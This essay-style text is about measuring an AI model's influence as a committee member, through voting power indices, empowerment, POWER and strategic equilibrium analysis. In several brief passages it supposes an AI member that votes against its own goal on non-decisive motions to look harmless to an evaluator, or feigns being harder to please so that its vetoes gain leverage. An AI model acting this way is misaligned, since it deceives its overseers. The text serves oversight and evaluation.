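Sher's objection matters less the more an AI member knows about how the others will vote. If Ann could see Bob's vote before casting hers, she would have complete control, and decisiveness would measure her influence accurately. An AI model that predicts its colleagues' votes well has part of this advantage, and reading years of minutes may let it predict them quite well. Decisiveness therefore seems a sensible worst-case figure for a capable model, even where it overstates what most people could do from the same seat.

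### Influence under different voting rules

The voting rule can change members' relative influence even if everyone keeps the same number of votes. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2019) gives the example of a hiring committee of three groups with 6, 5 and 3 votes, each voting as a block. With two candidates, any two groups can outvote the third, so all three have the same influence.

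For three candidates, Kurz and colleagues measure how sensitive the outcome is to each group's preferences. They take each of the 216 ways the groups could rank the candidates, replace one group's ranking with each of the five alternatives, and check whether the winner changes. They then scale the results so that a dictator scores 1 and a group whose ranking never affects the winner scores 0.

The Borda rule, for example, gives a candidate two points for each first place and one for each second place. In one case, the group of six ranks the candidates b, c, a, the group of five ranks them a, b, c, and the group of three ranks them c, b, a. Candidate b wins with 20 points, against 12 for c and 10 for a. Four of the five other rankings the largest group could submit would change the winner, as would three of the five for the middle group. The smallest group cannot change the winner. Repeating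 this count for all 216 cases, and for four other rules, gives these scores.

| Rule | 6 votes | 5 votes | 3 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places wins) | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Plurality with a runoff between the top two | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.500 |
| Borda | 0.681 | 0.597 | 0.361 |
| Copeland (most wins in head-to-head votes) | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.551 |
| Schulze (head-to-head votes, counting margins) | 0.597 | 0.528 | 0.528 |

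Under plurality rule with three candidates, the largest group's score is two-thirds. If the other two groups back the same candidate, they win by 8 votes to 6. If they back different candidates, which happens two-thirds of the time, the largest group gets whichever candidate it wants. Its score rises to 0.75 with four candidates and 0.8 with five. An AI model that holds the largest block under plurality rule would therefore gain influence whenever someone adds a candidate, even if its number of votes stays the same.

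The same thing happens in a much larger body, the executive board of the International Monetary Fund. Under its election rules, the board picks the managing director from a shortlist of three by "a majority of the votes cast", and Kurz and colleagues could not find out what that means if no candidate gets more than half. The United States, with about 16.5 percent of the votes, scores 0.703 under plurality and 0.665 with a runoff. Every other member has more influence with a runoff.

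These scores assume that members vote sincerely and that every ranking is equally likely. They also count any change of winner, whether or not the member could have foreseen it, so Ann and Bob would both score 1. Sher's objection fully applies to these scores.

The voting rule affects success too. In *Successful Voting in Weighted Committees and Shareholder Meetings*, Hörner, Mayer and Napel (2025) compare plurality, runoff, head-to-head and Borda voting. They find that plurality gives a member the best chance of getting its first choice when all members have equal weight.

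### Drafting, voting and guarantees

A member who draws up the options can have a large menu of outcomes even if its vote never matters. Suppose the committee must adopt one of three safety rules, called strict, medium and lax. The AI member picks two of them for the ballot, and all nine members then vote. Three of the eight people rank the rules strict, medium, lax. Three rank them medium, lax, strict, and two rank them lax, strict, medium. If the ballot offers strict and medium, five people vote for strict. If it offers medium and lax, six vote for medium. If it offers lax and strict, five vote for lax.

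The people settle each of these votes on their own, so the agent's vote never changes the result. But the agent can bring about any of the three rules by choosing what goes on the ballot. To measure this influence, the evaluator has to vary the agent's whole plan, including what it drafts, and trace each plan through to the outcome. The calculation holds the people's behavior fixed. With only two options on the ballot, they have no reason to vote against their real preferences, but in longer processes they may well change their plans once they see what the agent is doing.

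To avoid assuming anything about how the others will behave, an evaluator can ask what the agent could guarantee. Effectivity functions, which the game theorist Bezalel Peleg developed, list the sets of outcomes that each group of members can force the result into. In the drafting example, the AI member can force the result into any pair of rules by leaving the third off the ballot. It can therefore veto any one rule, but it can't guarantee that a particular rule is chosen.

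In an ordinary majority vote among nine members, any five can force a motion to pass or fail, and no smaller group can force either outcome. If a motion needs seven votes to pass, any three members can block it. A model with three seats could then block every motion by itself, but it would still need the votes of four people to pass one.

Effectivity functions need neither probabilities nor preferences, and they hold even if everyone else works against the agent, so they are useful for finding vetoes before anyone gives an AI model its seats. However, they miss anything an agent can do only some of the time. The ordinary AI member can't guarantee anything on its own, and neither could Luxembourg in 1958, but the AI member settles 27 percent of coin-toss votes and Luxembourg settled none.

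### Empowerment and POWER

Researchers in robotics and machine learning have their own measures of how much an agent can affect its surroundings. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into later states of its surroundings:

$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Here A is the agent's action, S is the later state, and I is their mutual information, the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its action. One bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities.

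Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a measure called POWER in work on whether AI systems tend to seek power. It is based on goals instead of information, and averages how well the agent could do on each of many possible goals. The evaluator doesn't have to know the agent's actual goal but does have to choose a distribution of possible ones.

The simplest comparison is an agent that can pick any one of m outcomes with certainty. Its menu has m outcomes and its empowerment is log₂ m bits. For POWER, suppose that each outcome's value to the agent is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn independently and uniformly. The chance that all m values are below x is xᵐ, so the expected value of the best one is

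$$\int_0^1 (1-x^m)\,dx = \frac{m}{m+1}$$

| Outcomes within reach | Menu size | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 bits | 0.800 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 bits | 0.941 |

All three measures rank these agents in the same order, but they increase by different amounts when an agent gains an extra outcome. A seventeenth outcome increases the size of the menu by one and empowerment by 0.09 bits. It increases POWER by only 0.003, because an agent with sixteen options can usually already find one that suits it.

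### What it is worth to see the other votes

The measures come apart when the agent is unsure how the others will vote. Suppose the AI member of the committee votes blind, before it knows how the eight people have voted. If it votes yes, the motion passes as long as at least four people vote yes, which happens in 163 of the 256 combinations, or 63.7 percent. If it votes no, the motion needs five of them, which happens in 93 combinations, or 36.3 percent. The vote is like a signal on a noisy line that garbles 36.3 percent of what it carries. For an error rate q, the most information such a line can carry is

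$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

With q = 93/256, this is 0.055 bits. The agent reaches the maximum by voting yes half the time.

If the AI member sees the other votes first, it knows when they have split four to four. Its influence is one bit in those 70 combinations, where its vote settles the result, and zero in the other 186, where its vote can't change it. The average over all 256 combinations is 70/256, or about 0.273 bits.

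Empowerment is thus five times higher for the agent that sees the votes, but ψ is 0.273 in both cases because ψ is calculated with the others' votes held fixed. The table also includes POWER, again with independent uniform values, and the three-site example. An agent with no influence would have a POWER of 0.5 in every case.

| | Yes or no, blind | Yes or no, sees votes | Three sites, blind | Three sites, sees votes |
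|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being decisive | 0.273 | 0.273 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected menu size | 1.273 | 1.273 | 2 | 2 |
| Empowerment in bits | 0.055 | 0.273 | 0.333 | 1 |
| POWER | 0.546 | 0.546 | 0.625 | 0.667 |

In the yes-or-no vote, seeing the other votes doesn't help the agent get the result it wants. If it wants the motion to pass, it votes yes whether or not it sees them. With three sites, seeing the other votes does help, because the agent can avoid wasting its own, and POWER rises from 0.625 to 0.667.

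The extra empowerment in the yes-or-no case still reflects an advantage. An agent that knows when its vote counts can vote against its own goal on all the other motions without changing the results, which is how the model with a reason to look harmless misled the evaluator in the earlier example. It could also trade away votes that it knows won't matter. Having all nine members vote at the same time removes this advantage, except to the extent that the agent can predict its colleagues' votes.

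Empowerment is also a poor measure of relative influence when the agent votes blind. Going from one seat to three raises ψ from 0.273 to 0.781, a little under threefold, but raises blind empowerment from 0.055 to 0.502 bits, more than ninefold. At small values, blind empowerment grows roughly with the square of ψ, so an evaluator who reported only bits would make a seat with modest influence look negligible.

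### Estimating the empowerment of language models

Calculating empowerment exactly requires a list of every action and its consequences, which doesn't exist for an agent that reads and writes text. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, therefore estimate empowerment from recordings of what agents did and what happened next. They convert each text description into a list of numbers and train neural networks to identify which situation actually followed, when the alternatives are picked at random from other recordings. They do this once using only the agent's current situation and once using its action as well. They use the improvement from adding the action to estimate how much information the action carries about the future.

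This method estimates the information in the actions the agent actually takes, whereas empowerment, as Klyubin and colleagues defined it, uses the best possible mix of actions. A committee member that always votes yes would score zero even if it held five of nine seats, because its votes carry no information. SKAI's voting record would also score close to zero, whatever its seat allowed it to do. A low score can therefore mean that the agent has little influence, or that it has plenty and hasn't used it.

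Song and colleagues first tested the method on small grid puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi, where they could also calculate the correct value directly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the correct values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. When they removed the instruction to reason before acting, the estimate fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid puzzle and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Across changes like this one, agents with higher estimates tended to score better on their tasks.

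They then ran four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In three of the four areas, models with higher empowerment did better, with rank correlations from 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth area, shopping, showed no such relationship, possibly because those tasks depended more on comparing prices than on finding the right page.

Some high scores were misleading. On a copy of Reddit, a Qwen model scored about as high as better-performing models because it left the test for real websites in 40 percent of its runs. In a customer-service test where every model failed nearly all the retail tasks, the weakest models scored highest. They invented invalid commands that each produced a different error message, and the method counted the variety of messages as influence.

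The most useful result for an evaluator comes from a website where the agent first had to find a hidden username and password. A version of GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones (the negative value is an approximation error). The method was given no information that logging in was important. A similar method might detect when an AI member gains access to the agenda or to other members' drafts.

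Song and colleagues say that empowerment leaves out influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. Its definition could in principle include this influence, since giving an opinion is an action and the committee's decision is a later state. But the estimate would need recordings of many meetings in which the agent's opinions varied, and like the effect, it could count coincidence as persuasion.

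### Which outcomes matter

The number of outcomes an agent can bring about depends on which outcomes the evaluator treats as different. In the budget example, the AI member can bring about any figure from 400,000 to 500,000 dollars. That is 11 outcomes (3.5 bits) in steps of 10,000 dollars, but 100,001 outcomes (16.6 bits) in steps of one dollar. POWER has the same problem if the evaluator gives every dollar figure an independent value, because the range will then nearly always include a figure with close to the highest possible value for the agent. For a budget, the width of the range is more informative than any of these counts.

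Basteck and Lojkine discuss an older example of the difficulty, in which someone who can already travel by blue car gains the option of a red one. A simple count shows more freedom, though hardly anything has changed. They therefore treat two outcomes as the same if the agent would be indifferent between them under every preference it might have. This works for people because we can make reasonable assumptions about their preferences, but it doesn't work for an AI model whose goals are unknown, since the evaluator has no grounds for ruling out that the model cares about the car's color.

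The evaluator can instead count only differences that matter to the people affected, using Basteck and Lojkine's concept of an agent's menu for others. This menu, which they define alongside the agent's menu for itself, is the set of results the agent can bring about for another person or group. In their example, three agents take turns to choose from three objects, a, b and c, and the second and third agents both like a best and c least. If the first agent takes a, the second gets b and the third gets c. If it takes b, the second gets a and the third gets c, and if it takes c, the second gets a and the third gets b. The first agent can bring about three different results for the other two together, and two for the second agent alone. If the first agent were an AI model, the evaluator could count these results without knowing which object the model wanted.

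Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go further and measure the power of the people instead of the agent's. They want AI systems to preserve that power without having to guess what anyone wants. Their method takes a wide range of goals that a person might have and estimates, from a model of how people behave, the probability C that the person would attain each one. More distant goals count for less. The person's power, in bits, is

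$$\log_2 \sum_{\text{goals}} C^{\zeta}$$

A person who can choose among k goals and is sure to attain whichever one they choose has log₂ k bits, the same as with empowerment. The exponent ζ (zeta), which is greater than 1, makes reliable options count for more than uncertain ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2, at which two goals that a person is certain to attain are worth 1 bit and four goals with a 50 percent chance each are worth 0 bits.

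Unlike empowerment, this measure allows for human error. If people are more likely to pick the wrong option when there are many, adding options eventually reduces their power, even though a count of the options would keep rising. For a person who makes mistakes at a particular rate, the formula in *A Fair Objective* puts the best number of options at about 19. With that many, the person picks the intended one just over half the time.

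In the committee of nine, under random voting, each person has a 63.7 percent chance of getting the result they want, whether they want a motion to pass or to fail. With ζ at 1, the sum inside the logarithm is 1.27, the same as the expected menu size. With ζ at 2, it is 0.81, on a scale where a person with no influence has 0.5 and a dictator has 2. If the AI model takes three seats instead of one, each person's figure falls from 0.81 to 0.67. A regulator can use this drop to measure how much influence the people have lost, without knowing what the model would do with its three seats.

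Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper contains proofs and small worked cases but no experiment. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), includes a learning experiment in a simple grid world. Both call for trials with real people, and both warn that a system could end up with a convenient but inaccurate model of the world and so overestimate how much power people have. The 2026 paper adds that the choice of goals can also cause such errors. If the list of goals for the committee contains only "the motion passes" and "the motion fails", the measure leaves out a member who mainly wants to be able to reverse the decision next year.

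## Calculating influence when the members act strategically

Coin tosses are a poor model of members who have goals, watch one another and plan ahead. In the 1990s, the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis made this criticism of studies of voting in the European Union. They argued that power indices leave out preferences, institutions and strategies, and in 2001 they called for a moratorium on such studies. In *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, Napel and Widgrén (2003) reject the moratorium because indices can still help in choosing fair voting weights, but they agree that a voting rule alone cannot explain particular decisions.

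A voting power index can overstate some members' influence when members act strategically. *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index* (Schmidtchen and Steunenberg, 2011) uses an example from Napel and Widgrén in which a motion passes if A and at least one of B and C vote for it. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for each of the others. But if A also writes the motion, A can offer B a token concession and go to C if B refuses. B knows this and accepts, and C would do the same, so neither has any real say over the motion's content.

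This holds only if B and C cannot agree to refuse together. If copies of one AI model held both seats, they might refuse together without any agreement, and A would have to bargain with them.

### The steps of the calculation

To account for strategic behavior, an evaluator can calculate what members pursuing their goals would do and then see how the result depends on the agent's goal.

1. Write down the order of moves, what each member can do and see at each point, and what happens if nothing passes.
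2. Assume a goal for every member, including the agent.
3. Solve for the equilibrium, usually by working backwards from the last move.
4. Give the agent a different goal, keep the other members' goals the same, and solve again.
5. Record how far the outcome moved.
6. Repeat this for many combinations of goals and take the average.

In the earlier budget example, eight people wanted budgets of 100,000 dollars, 200,000 and so on up to 800,000. When the committee adopted the median of nine figures, the AI member could set the budget anywhere from 400,000 to 500,000. Suppose the AI member instead proposes a figure that the committee must accept or reject as it stands. Five votes are enough to pass it, and if it fails there is no budget.

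Working backwards, we find that each person accepts any proposal at least as close to their ideal as zero is. Someone who wants 500,000 will therefore accept anything up to a million. The AI member votes for its own proposal and needs four more votes. The four people who want the most will vote for any figure up to a million. If the AI's goal is 600,000 it gets 600,000, and if its goal is 900,000 it gets 900,000. Its sensitivity, the change in the outcome divided by the change in its goal, is 1.

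If last year's budget of 450,000 stays in force after a rejection, the AI member gets 550,000 with either goal, because the person who wants 500,000 won't accept more than that. Its sensitivity between those two goals is therefore 0, and it can bring about only budgets from 350,000 to 550,000. The number of votes is the same in both versions, so an evaluator who looked only at votes would miss the difference.

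### The strategic power index

Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt proposed a different way to use the equilibrium in 1999. Their strategic power index compares how close the outcome comes, on average, to what each member wants. A member's ideal point λ is the outcome it likes best, and x\* is the equilibrium outcome. The evaluator draws the ideal points and the status quo at random many times, solves for the equilibrium each time, and averages the distance between the outcome and the member's ideal point:

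$$\Delta_i = E\,|\lambda_i - x^*| \qquad\qquad \text{index}_i = \frac{\Delta_d - \Delta_i}{\Delta_d}$$

Here d is a dummy player, whose ideal point varies over the same range but who has no part in the decision. A member who always gets its ideal point scores 1, and one who does no better than the dummy scores 0.

Napel and Widgrén object that the index measures success rather than influence. They imagine a group of boys whose leader proposes what to do each afternoon, subject to a majority vote. The leader's little brother comes along but has no vote. The brothers often like the same things, so the little brother is happier with the choice, on average, than the boys who vote. The index therefore ranks him above them.

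In another of their examples, which Schmidtchen and Steunenberg retell, three members decide by majority among the positions −1, 0 and 1, with 0 as the status quo. One member always wants 0, while the other two are equally likely to want any of the three. On average, the outcome is 2/9 away from what the first member wants and 4/9 away from what each of the others wants. The first member has the best score but no influence, because removing its vote would change nothing. The status quo would still survive unless the other two agreed to leave it.

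Schmidtchen and Steunenberg answer that these examples build luck into the assumptions. They designed the index for a veil of ignorance, where the evaluator knows nothing about anyone's goals and draws every ideal point independently from the same uniform distribution. All members are then equally likely to agree with the leader, and comparing them with the dummy removes the remaining luck. The little brother is not a dummy in their sense, because his preferences follow his brother's. They also argue that members often care about success, especially in a committee that can only accept or reject others' proposals.

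The first part of this defense has some mathematical support. Felsenthal and Machover proved that if the proposal, the status quo and all the ideal points are random and independent, the index equals ψ multiplied by a constant, which is 1 when there are only two possible outcomes. This result is another form of Penrose's correction for luck, and it fails for the same reason when members' goals are related.

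An AI member's goals may well be related to those of the other members. Developers train many models to be agreeable, and a model that has picked up its colleagues' views would resemble the little brother. It would score high on the index even if it had no vote and nobody read its opinions.

### An agenda setter and five voters

Napel and Widgrén measure sensitivity instead. In their main example, an agenda setter proposes a policy between 0 and 1. The proposal passes if at least four of five voters accept it; otherwise the policy stays at 0. The setter's ideal point is σ (sigma), and everyone prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal.

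A voter with ideal point λ accepts any proposal up to 2λ, which is as far above the ideal as the status quo is below it. The setter can afford to lose one vote, so it ignores the voter with the lowest ideal point and has to satisfy the one with the second-lowest, λ₍₂₎. The outcome is therefore

$$x^* = \min(\sigma,\; 2\lambda_{(2)})$$

Suppose the voters' ideal points are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. A setter who wants 0.5 gets 0.5. A small change in the setter's goal moves the outcome by the same amount, and a small change in any voter's goal doesn't affect it. A setter who wants 0.8 can get only 0.6. A small change in the setter's goal now has no effect on the outcome, but if the voter at 0.3 moves to 0.31, the outcome rises to 0.62. That voter's sensitivity is 2, and the other four voters' sensitivities are still 0.

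To find the averages, let all six ideal points be independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The setter gets its ideal point if at most one voter is below σ/2. For a given σ, the probability of this is

$$\left(1-\frac{\sigma}{2}\right)^5 + 5\,\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(1-\frac{\sigma}{2}\right)^4$$

This is 0.633 when σ is 0.5 and 0.188 when σ is 1. Its average over all values of σ is 0.625, which is the setter's average sensitivity. In the other 37.5 percent of cases, one of the five voters has a sensitivity of 2. Each voter is equally likely to be that one, so a voter's average sensitivity is 0.375 × 2/5, or 0.15.

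Influence looks much more even when it is calculated from the voting rule alone. The setter can withhold a proposal, so this calculation treats it as a sixth member whose yes vote is required. The setter is decisive when at least four of the five voters vote yes, in 6 of 32 combinations. A voter is decisive when the setter and exactly three of the other four voters vote yes, in 4 of 32 combinations.

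| | Setter | Each voter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose-Banzhaf measure | 0.188 | 0.125 | 1.5 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.625 | 0.150 | 4.2 |

The ratios differ because the rule-based calculation leaves out the content of the proposal. It includes the setter's power to stop a motion, but not the power to choose its content. It also counts a voter as decisive whenever changing that vote would change the result, even though the setter would usually have written a proposal that the voter preferred to the status quo. A change in the voter's goal affects the proposal only 7.5 percent of the time. In each of those cases, the outcome moves twice as far as the voter's goal did; otherwise, the ratio would be above 8.

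If the five voters act as one body with the ideal point λ₍₂₎, the body's average sensitivity is 0.75, slightly more than the setter's. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg point out that a rule-based index can badly misjudge how power is divided between a proposer and such a body. When a proposer needs all five members of a council to agree, the Shapley-Shubik index gives each of the six players 1/6. The members' shares would add up to 5/6 of the power for the council, although neither side can do anything without the other.

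The setter scores 0.65 on the strategic power index because its average distance from the outcome is 0.112, compared with 0.321 for an independent dummy. A bystander with exactly the same ideal point as the setter would also score 0.65, but would have a sensitivity of zero.

The same formula shows how drafting the proposal would change the influence of the AI member of the committee of nine. If the committee adopts the median of the members' figures, every member has an average sensitivity of 1/9, or 0.11. If the AI member makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal that needs four of the eight people's votes, and the status quo is 0, its average sensitivity is 0.92 and each person's is 0.02. Treating the AI as only an ordinary member with a veto would give 0.64 for the AI and 0.14 for each person. A regulator concerned about how many seats a model has should therefore also ask who writes the proposals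 and whether anyone can amend them.

### Which goals to assume

These averages depend on the assumption that every goal is equally likely. In the example with five voters, the setter's average sensitivity changes a lot if its ideal point is always in the lower half of the range or always in the upper half.

| Setter's ideal point | Setter | Each voter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 15.2 |
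| Between 0 and 1 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 4.2 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 1.6 |

A setter with modest aims usually gets what it wants, so the outcome depends on its goal. If its aims are extreme, it more often has to settle for what the voters will accept, which makes the outcome depend on the voters' goals.

*Strategic vs. Non-strategic Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers* (Napel and Widgrén, 2011) found that such assumptions also affect comparisons among voters. It modeled the EU's consultation procedure, in which the European Commission proposes a law and the Council of Ministers can pass it by qualified majority or amend it unanimously. When the Commission's ideal point was drawn independently from the same distribution as the Council members', the members' relative influence was close to the values from the traditional indices. When the Commission was aligned with the median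 Council member, the two differed substantially. If the Commission can pass its own ideal policy, it makes no difference which country would have cast the decisive vote, and this affects large and small countries differently.

The agreement in the case where the Commission is independent is some reassurance about using rule-based measures to compare voters with one another, but not about using them to compare a voter with the agenda setter. An AI drafter told to write something the committee will probably accept is also more like the Commission aligned with the median than the independent one.

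An evaluator who doesn't know the drafter's goal can repeat the calculation with several distributions and report the range of results. The evaluator can also measure influence without assuming a distribution for the drafter's goal. In the five-voter example, the setter can bring about any policy from 0 to 2λ₍₂₎ or 1, whichever is lower. This range doesn't depend on the setter's goal, and its average width is 0.625. The setter's average sensitivity is also 0.625 when all its goals are equally likely, because changing a goal inside the range moves the outcome by the same amount, while changing a goal outside it has no effect.

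### Whether power can depend on preferences

Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler argued in 2005 that a measure of power should not refer to the member's preferences, because power is an ability, and someone may be able to do a thing without wanting to. In their view, a player's power lies "in, and only in, the strategies available to her" under the game form, so it doesn't depend on how she would play in equilibrium. For example, a committee member who could veto a motion has that power even if she would never use it.

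Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reply that what one player can bring about depends on what the others do, and the others respond to what they think that player wants. For example, when Muammar Gaddafi ruled Libya, how much he could buy with its oil wealth depended on what other governments thought he would do with imported chemicals and engineering parts, so the rules of trade alone could not have shown how much he could obtain.

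Napel and Widgrén also doubt that anyone can draw a firm line between being unable and being unwilling. Braham and Holler would let an evaluator remove an option from the game if a phobia prevents someone from taking it, but not if the person merely dislikes it a lot. Napel and Widgrén give the example of someone who always takes the stairs. Under that rule, the lift is not an option if the reason is claustrophobia, but it still is if the reason is a strong wish to exercise. Aversion turns into phobia gradually, so any point at which measured power changes sharply looks arbitrary.

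Schmidtchen and Steunenberg find the whole argument too concerned with words. They think power has no single correct meaning and that a definition should suit the question being asked. That is reasonable, but an index of average success is still unsuitable when the question is how much an outcome depends on an agent.

Basteck and Lojkine combine the strengths of both positions. They hold the other members' preferences fixed, because these limit what the agent can achieve, and vary the agent's own. The measure therefore reflects what the agent could bring about rather than what it wants, which meets Braham and Holler's main concern. Since the calculation doesn't use the agent's actual goal, the approach looks well suited to an AI system whose goal is unknown.

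When the committee adopts the median budget, an AI member's menu doesn't depend on its true goal, so an evaluator can calculate the menu without knowing the goal. But the AI member's sensitivity to a small change of goal varies with the goal, and is 1 if it wants 450,000 and 0 if it wants 700,000. An evaluator who wants to avoid guessing the goal should therefore report the range of sensitivities, or an average over many goals, instead of the sensitivity at a single goal.

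The approach is less complete when members move in sequence or try to anticipate each other. Even if the other members' preferences are held fixed, they may act differently if they think the agent's goal has changed. Basteck and Lojkine consider only strategy-proof rules and leave such adjustments to future work.

Napel and Widgrén distinguish two kinds of change in a player's preferences. If the other players anticipate the change, they can revise their plans, so the evaluator has to solve the whole game again. If they don't, they play as they would have against the old preferences, and the evaluator only needs to recalculate the agent's own choice. In this second case, the agent's influence depends on what the others believe its goal is, so the evaluator needs to know that belief but still doesn't need to know the real goal.

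### Goals that the other members cannot see

A two-player game shows the difference this makes. A person who wants the policy to be 1 proposes a value between 0 and 1. An AI system with ideal point L can accept the proposal or veto it, and a veto leaves the policy at 0. L is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

If the person knows L, the solution is the same as for the agenda setter. The AI accepts anything up to 2L, so the person proposes 2L or 1, whichever is lower. The outcome rises steadily with L until L reaches 0.5, then stays at 1.

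If the person doesn't know L, a proposal of x passes with probability 1 − x/2. Suppose the person's dissatisfaction is proportional to the distance between the outcome and 1. The best proposal is then the one with the highest average outcome:

$$x\left(1-\frac{x}{2}\right)$$

This is highest at x = 1, so the person proposes 1. The AI accepts if L is at least 0.5, and otherwise the outcome is 0.

The AI's choice now determines the outcome, but a measure based on small changes in its goal would not detect this. Moving L from 0.3 to 0.31 leaves the outcome at 0, and moving it from 0.7 to 0.71 leaves it at 1. The outcome changes only when L crosses 0.5, where it jumps from 0 to 1. An evaluator can detect the jump by drawing two goals at random and comparing the outcomes.

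The result also depends on how the person feels about risk. If the person's dissatisfaction rises with the square of the distance, a veto is relatively worse, and the best proposal is 2/3. The AI accepts this proposal if L is at least 1/3.

| What the proposer knows | Average outcome | Average distance from L | Average sensitivity to small changes | Average change between two random goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
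| L | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Not L, proposes 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Not L, proposes 2/3 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.30 |

Hiding the AI's goal from a proposer who offers 1 reduces the AI's influence to zero on one measure and increases it by half on another. The AI's average success doesn't change, but the proposer is worse off because it can no longer offer exactly as much as the AI will tolerate. A more cautious proposer offers less, and then the AI gains from the secrecy.

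Members will usually have some idea of what an AI colleague wants, but they may be wrong. Suppose the person is sure that L is 0.2 and proposes 0.4. The AI can then choose only between 0.4 and 0, whatever its real goal is. An AI whose ideal point is really 0.45 benefits a lot from the mistake, because it gets 0.4 instead of the 0.9 that an informed proposer would have offered. An AI able to plan ahead could therefore have a reason to seem harder to please than it is. It would keep up that impression partly through its vetoes, so an evaluator shouldn't take its veto record as direct evidence of its goal.

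In longer games, members update their beliefs as they watch one another, and the evaluator has to specify what they believe at each stage. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg note that their approach can also cover players with hidden goals if the evaluator makes assumptions about the possible types of player. Those assumptions are hard to check for an AI member, but the evaluator can at least ask the other members what they think it wants.

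### Substituting other goals

Görlach and Motz proposed a general measure in 2024 that replaces a player's preferences with different ones and records how much the outcome probabilities change. According to De Luca's *Mapping Power Relations* (2025), they scale the result against the change that would occur if all the players adopted the substitute preferences. A player who can cause that whole change alone is a "local dictator". In voting games, suitable averages of the measure reproduce the Penrose-Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik results.

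Choosing the substitutes is the difficult part. De Luca writes that Görlach and Motz leave the set of relevant preferences to the researcher's judgment. Basteck and Lojkine describe the substitutes as the other players' preferences, and object that this makes it impossible to measure the power of someone acting alone. Restricting the substitutes this way would also be strange for an AI system, since the worrying goals might be ones that nobody else on the committee has.

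De Luca's own framework removes this choice by describing goals in terms of how much weight a player gives to each player's payoff, including its own. A positive weight means that it wants to help that player, and a negative weight means that it wants to do harm. To find the influence of player i on player j, De Luca compares what j gets when i cares only about helping j with what j gets when i cares only about harming j:

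$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{E_j(i \text{ helps } j) - E_j(i \text{ harms } j)}{E_j(\text{all help } j) - E_j(\text{all harm } j)}$$

E_j is j's expected payoff in equilibrium. In the basic version, the other players keep their ordinary selfish goals.

The prisoner's dilemma is a convenient test. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the second player is selfish, it defects whatever the first does. It then gets 3 if the first player cooperates to help it, and 1 if the first player defects to harm it. The second player's payoff would be 3 if both players tried to raise it and 0 if both tried to lower it, so the first player's influence over that payoff is (3 − 1)/3, or 2/3. By the same method, the first player's influence over its own payoff is only 1/3.

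An evaluator can calculate the figure of 2/3 without knowing what the first player wants, using the payoffs of the person affected and the goals of the other players. This makes the calculation a natural way to estimate how badly an AI system could hurt a particular person if it were hostile. Calculating the system's influence over its own payoff makes less sense, because that payoff may be unknown.

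The measure covers only the range between devoted help and deliberate harm, but an AI system might do the most damage while pursuing something unrelated to the person. It can also be negative when a player's attempt to help backfires. De Luca's examples are a standard model of competing firms and small games with two or three players, so it is unclear how well the calculations would work for a real committee with drafting, discussion and several rounds of votes.

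### More than one equilibrium

When a game has several equilibria, the measured influence depends on which one the evaluator uses. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg discuss three legislators, A, B and C, who decide by majority whether to raise their own pay. Each would like the raise but would rather not be seen voting for it. A legislator's payoff is 2 if the raise passes without their vote, 1 if it passes with their vote, 0 if it fails and they voted against it, and −1 if it fails and they voted for it.

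If they vote in alphabetical order, backward reasoning gives only one solution. A votes against the raise, knowing that B and C will then have to vote for it to get it. A does best because it can leave the embarrassing votes to the others, which Schmidtchen and Steunenberg see as the advantage of moving first. But A has no influence over whether the raise passes, since B and C would pass it even if A sincerely opposed it. An evaluator would find that A has influence only by counting who voted for the raise as part of the outcome.

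If the legislators vote at the same time, there are four equilibria without random choices. In three of them, two legislators vote for the raise and the other votes against. In the fourth, everyone votes against, because nobody can pass the raise alone. Suppose A comes to oppose the raise and always votes against it. Two equilibria remain, one in which B and C pass the raise and one in which they both vote against. If the evaluator treats all the equilibria as equally likely, A's change of goal lowers the chance that the raise passes by 25 percentage points, from 75 to 50 percent. If the raise was instead certain to pass before the change, the drop is zero if B and C still coordinate to pass it, and 100 points if A's opposition makes them give up.

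Napel and Widgrén suggest either selecting one equilibrium or assigning a probability to each. De Luca averages over only the efficient equilibria, meaning those for which no other equilibrium would be better for some members and worse for none. This excludes the unanimous vote against the raise when all three want it, but not when A opposes it, so A's influence comes to 50 points. None of these choices follows from the voting rule. An evaluator who has seen the members handle similar situations may have good grounds for picking one. Without such grounds, the evaluator should report the results for several.

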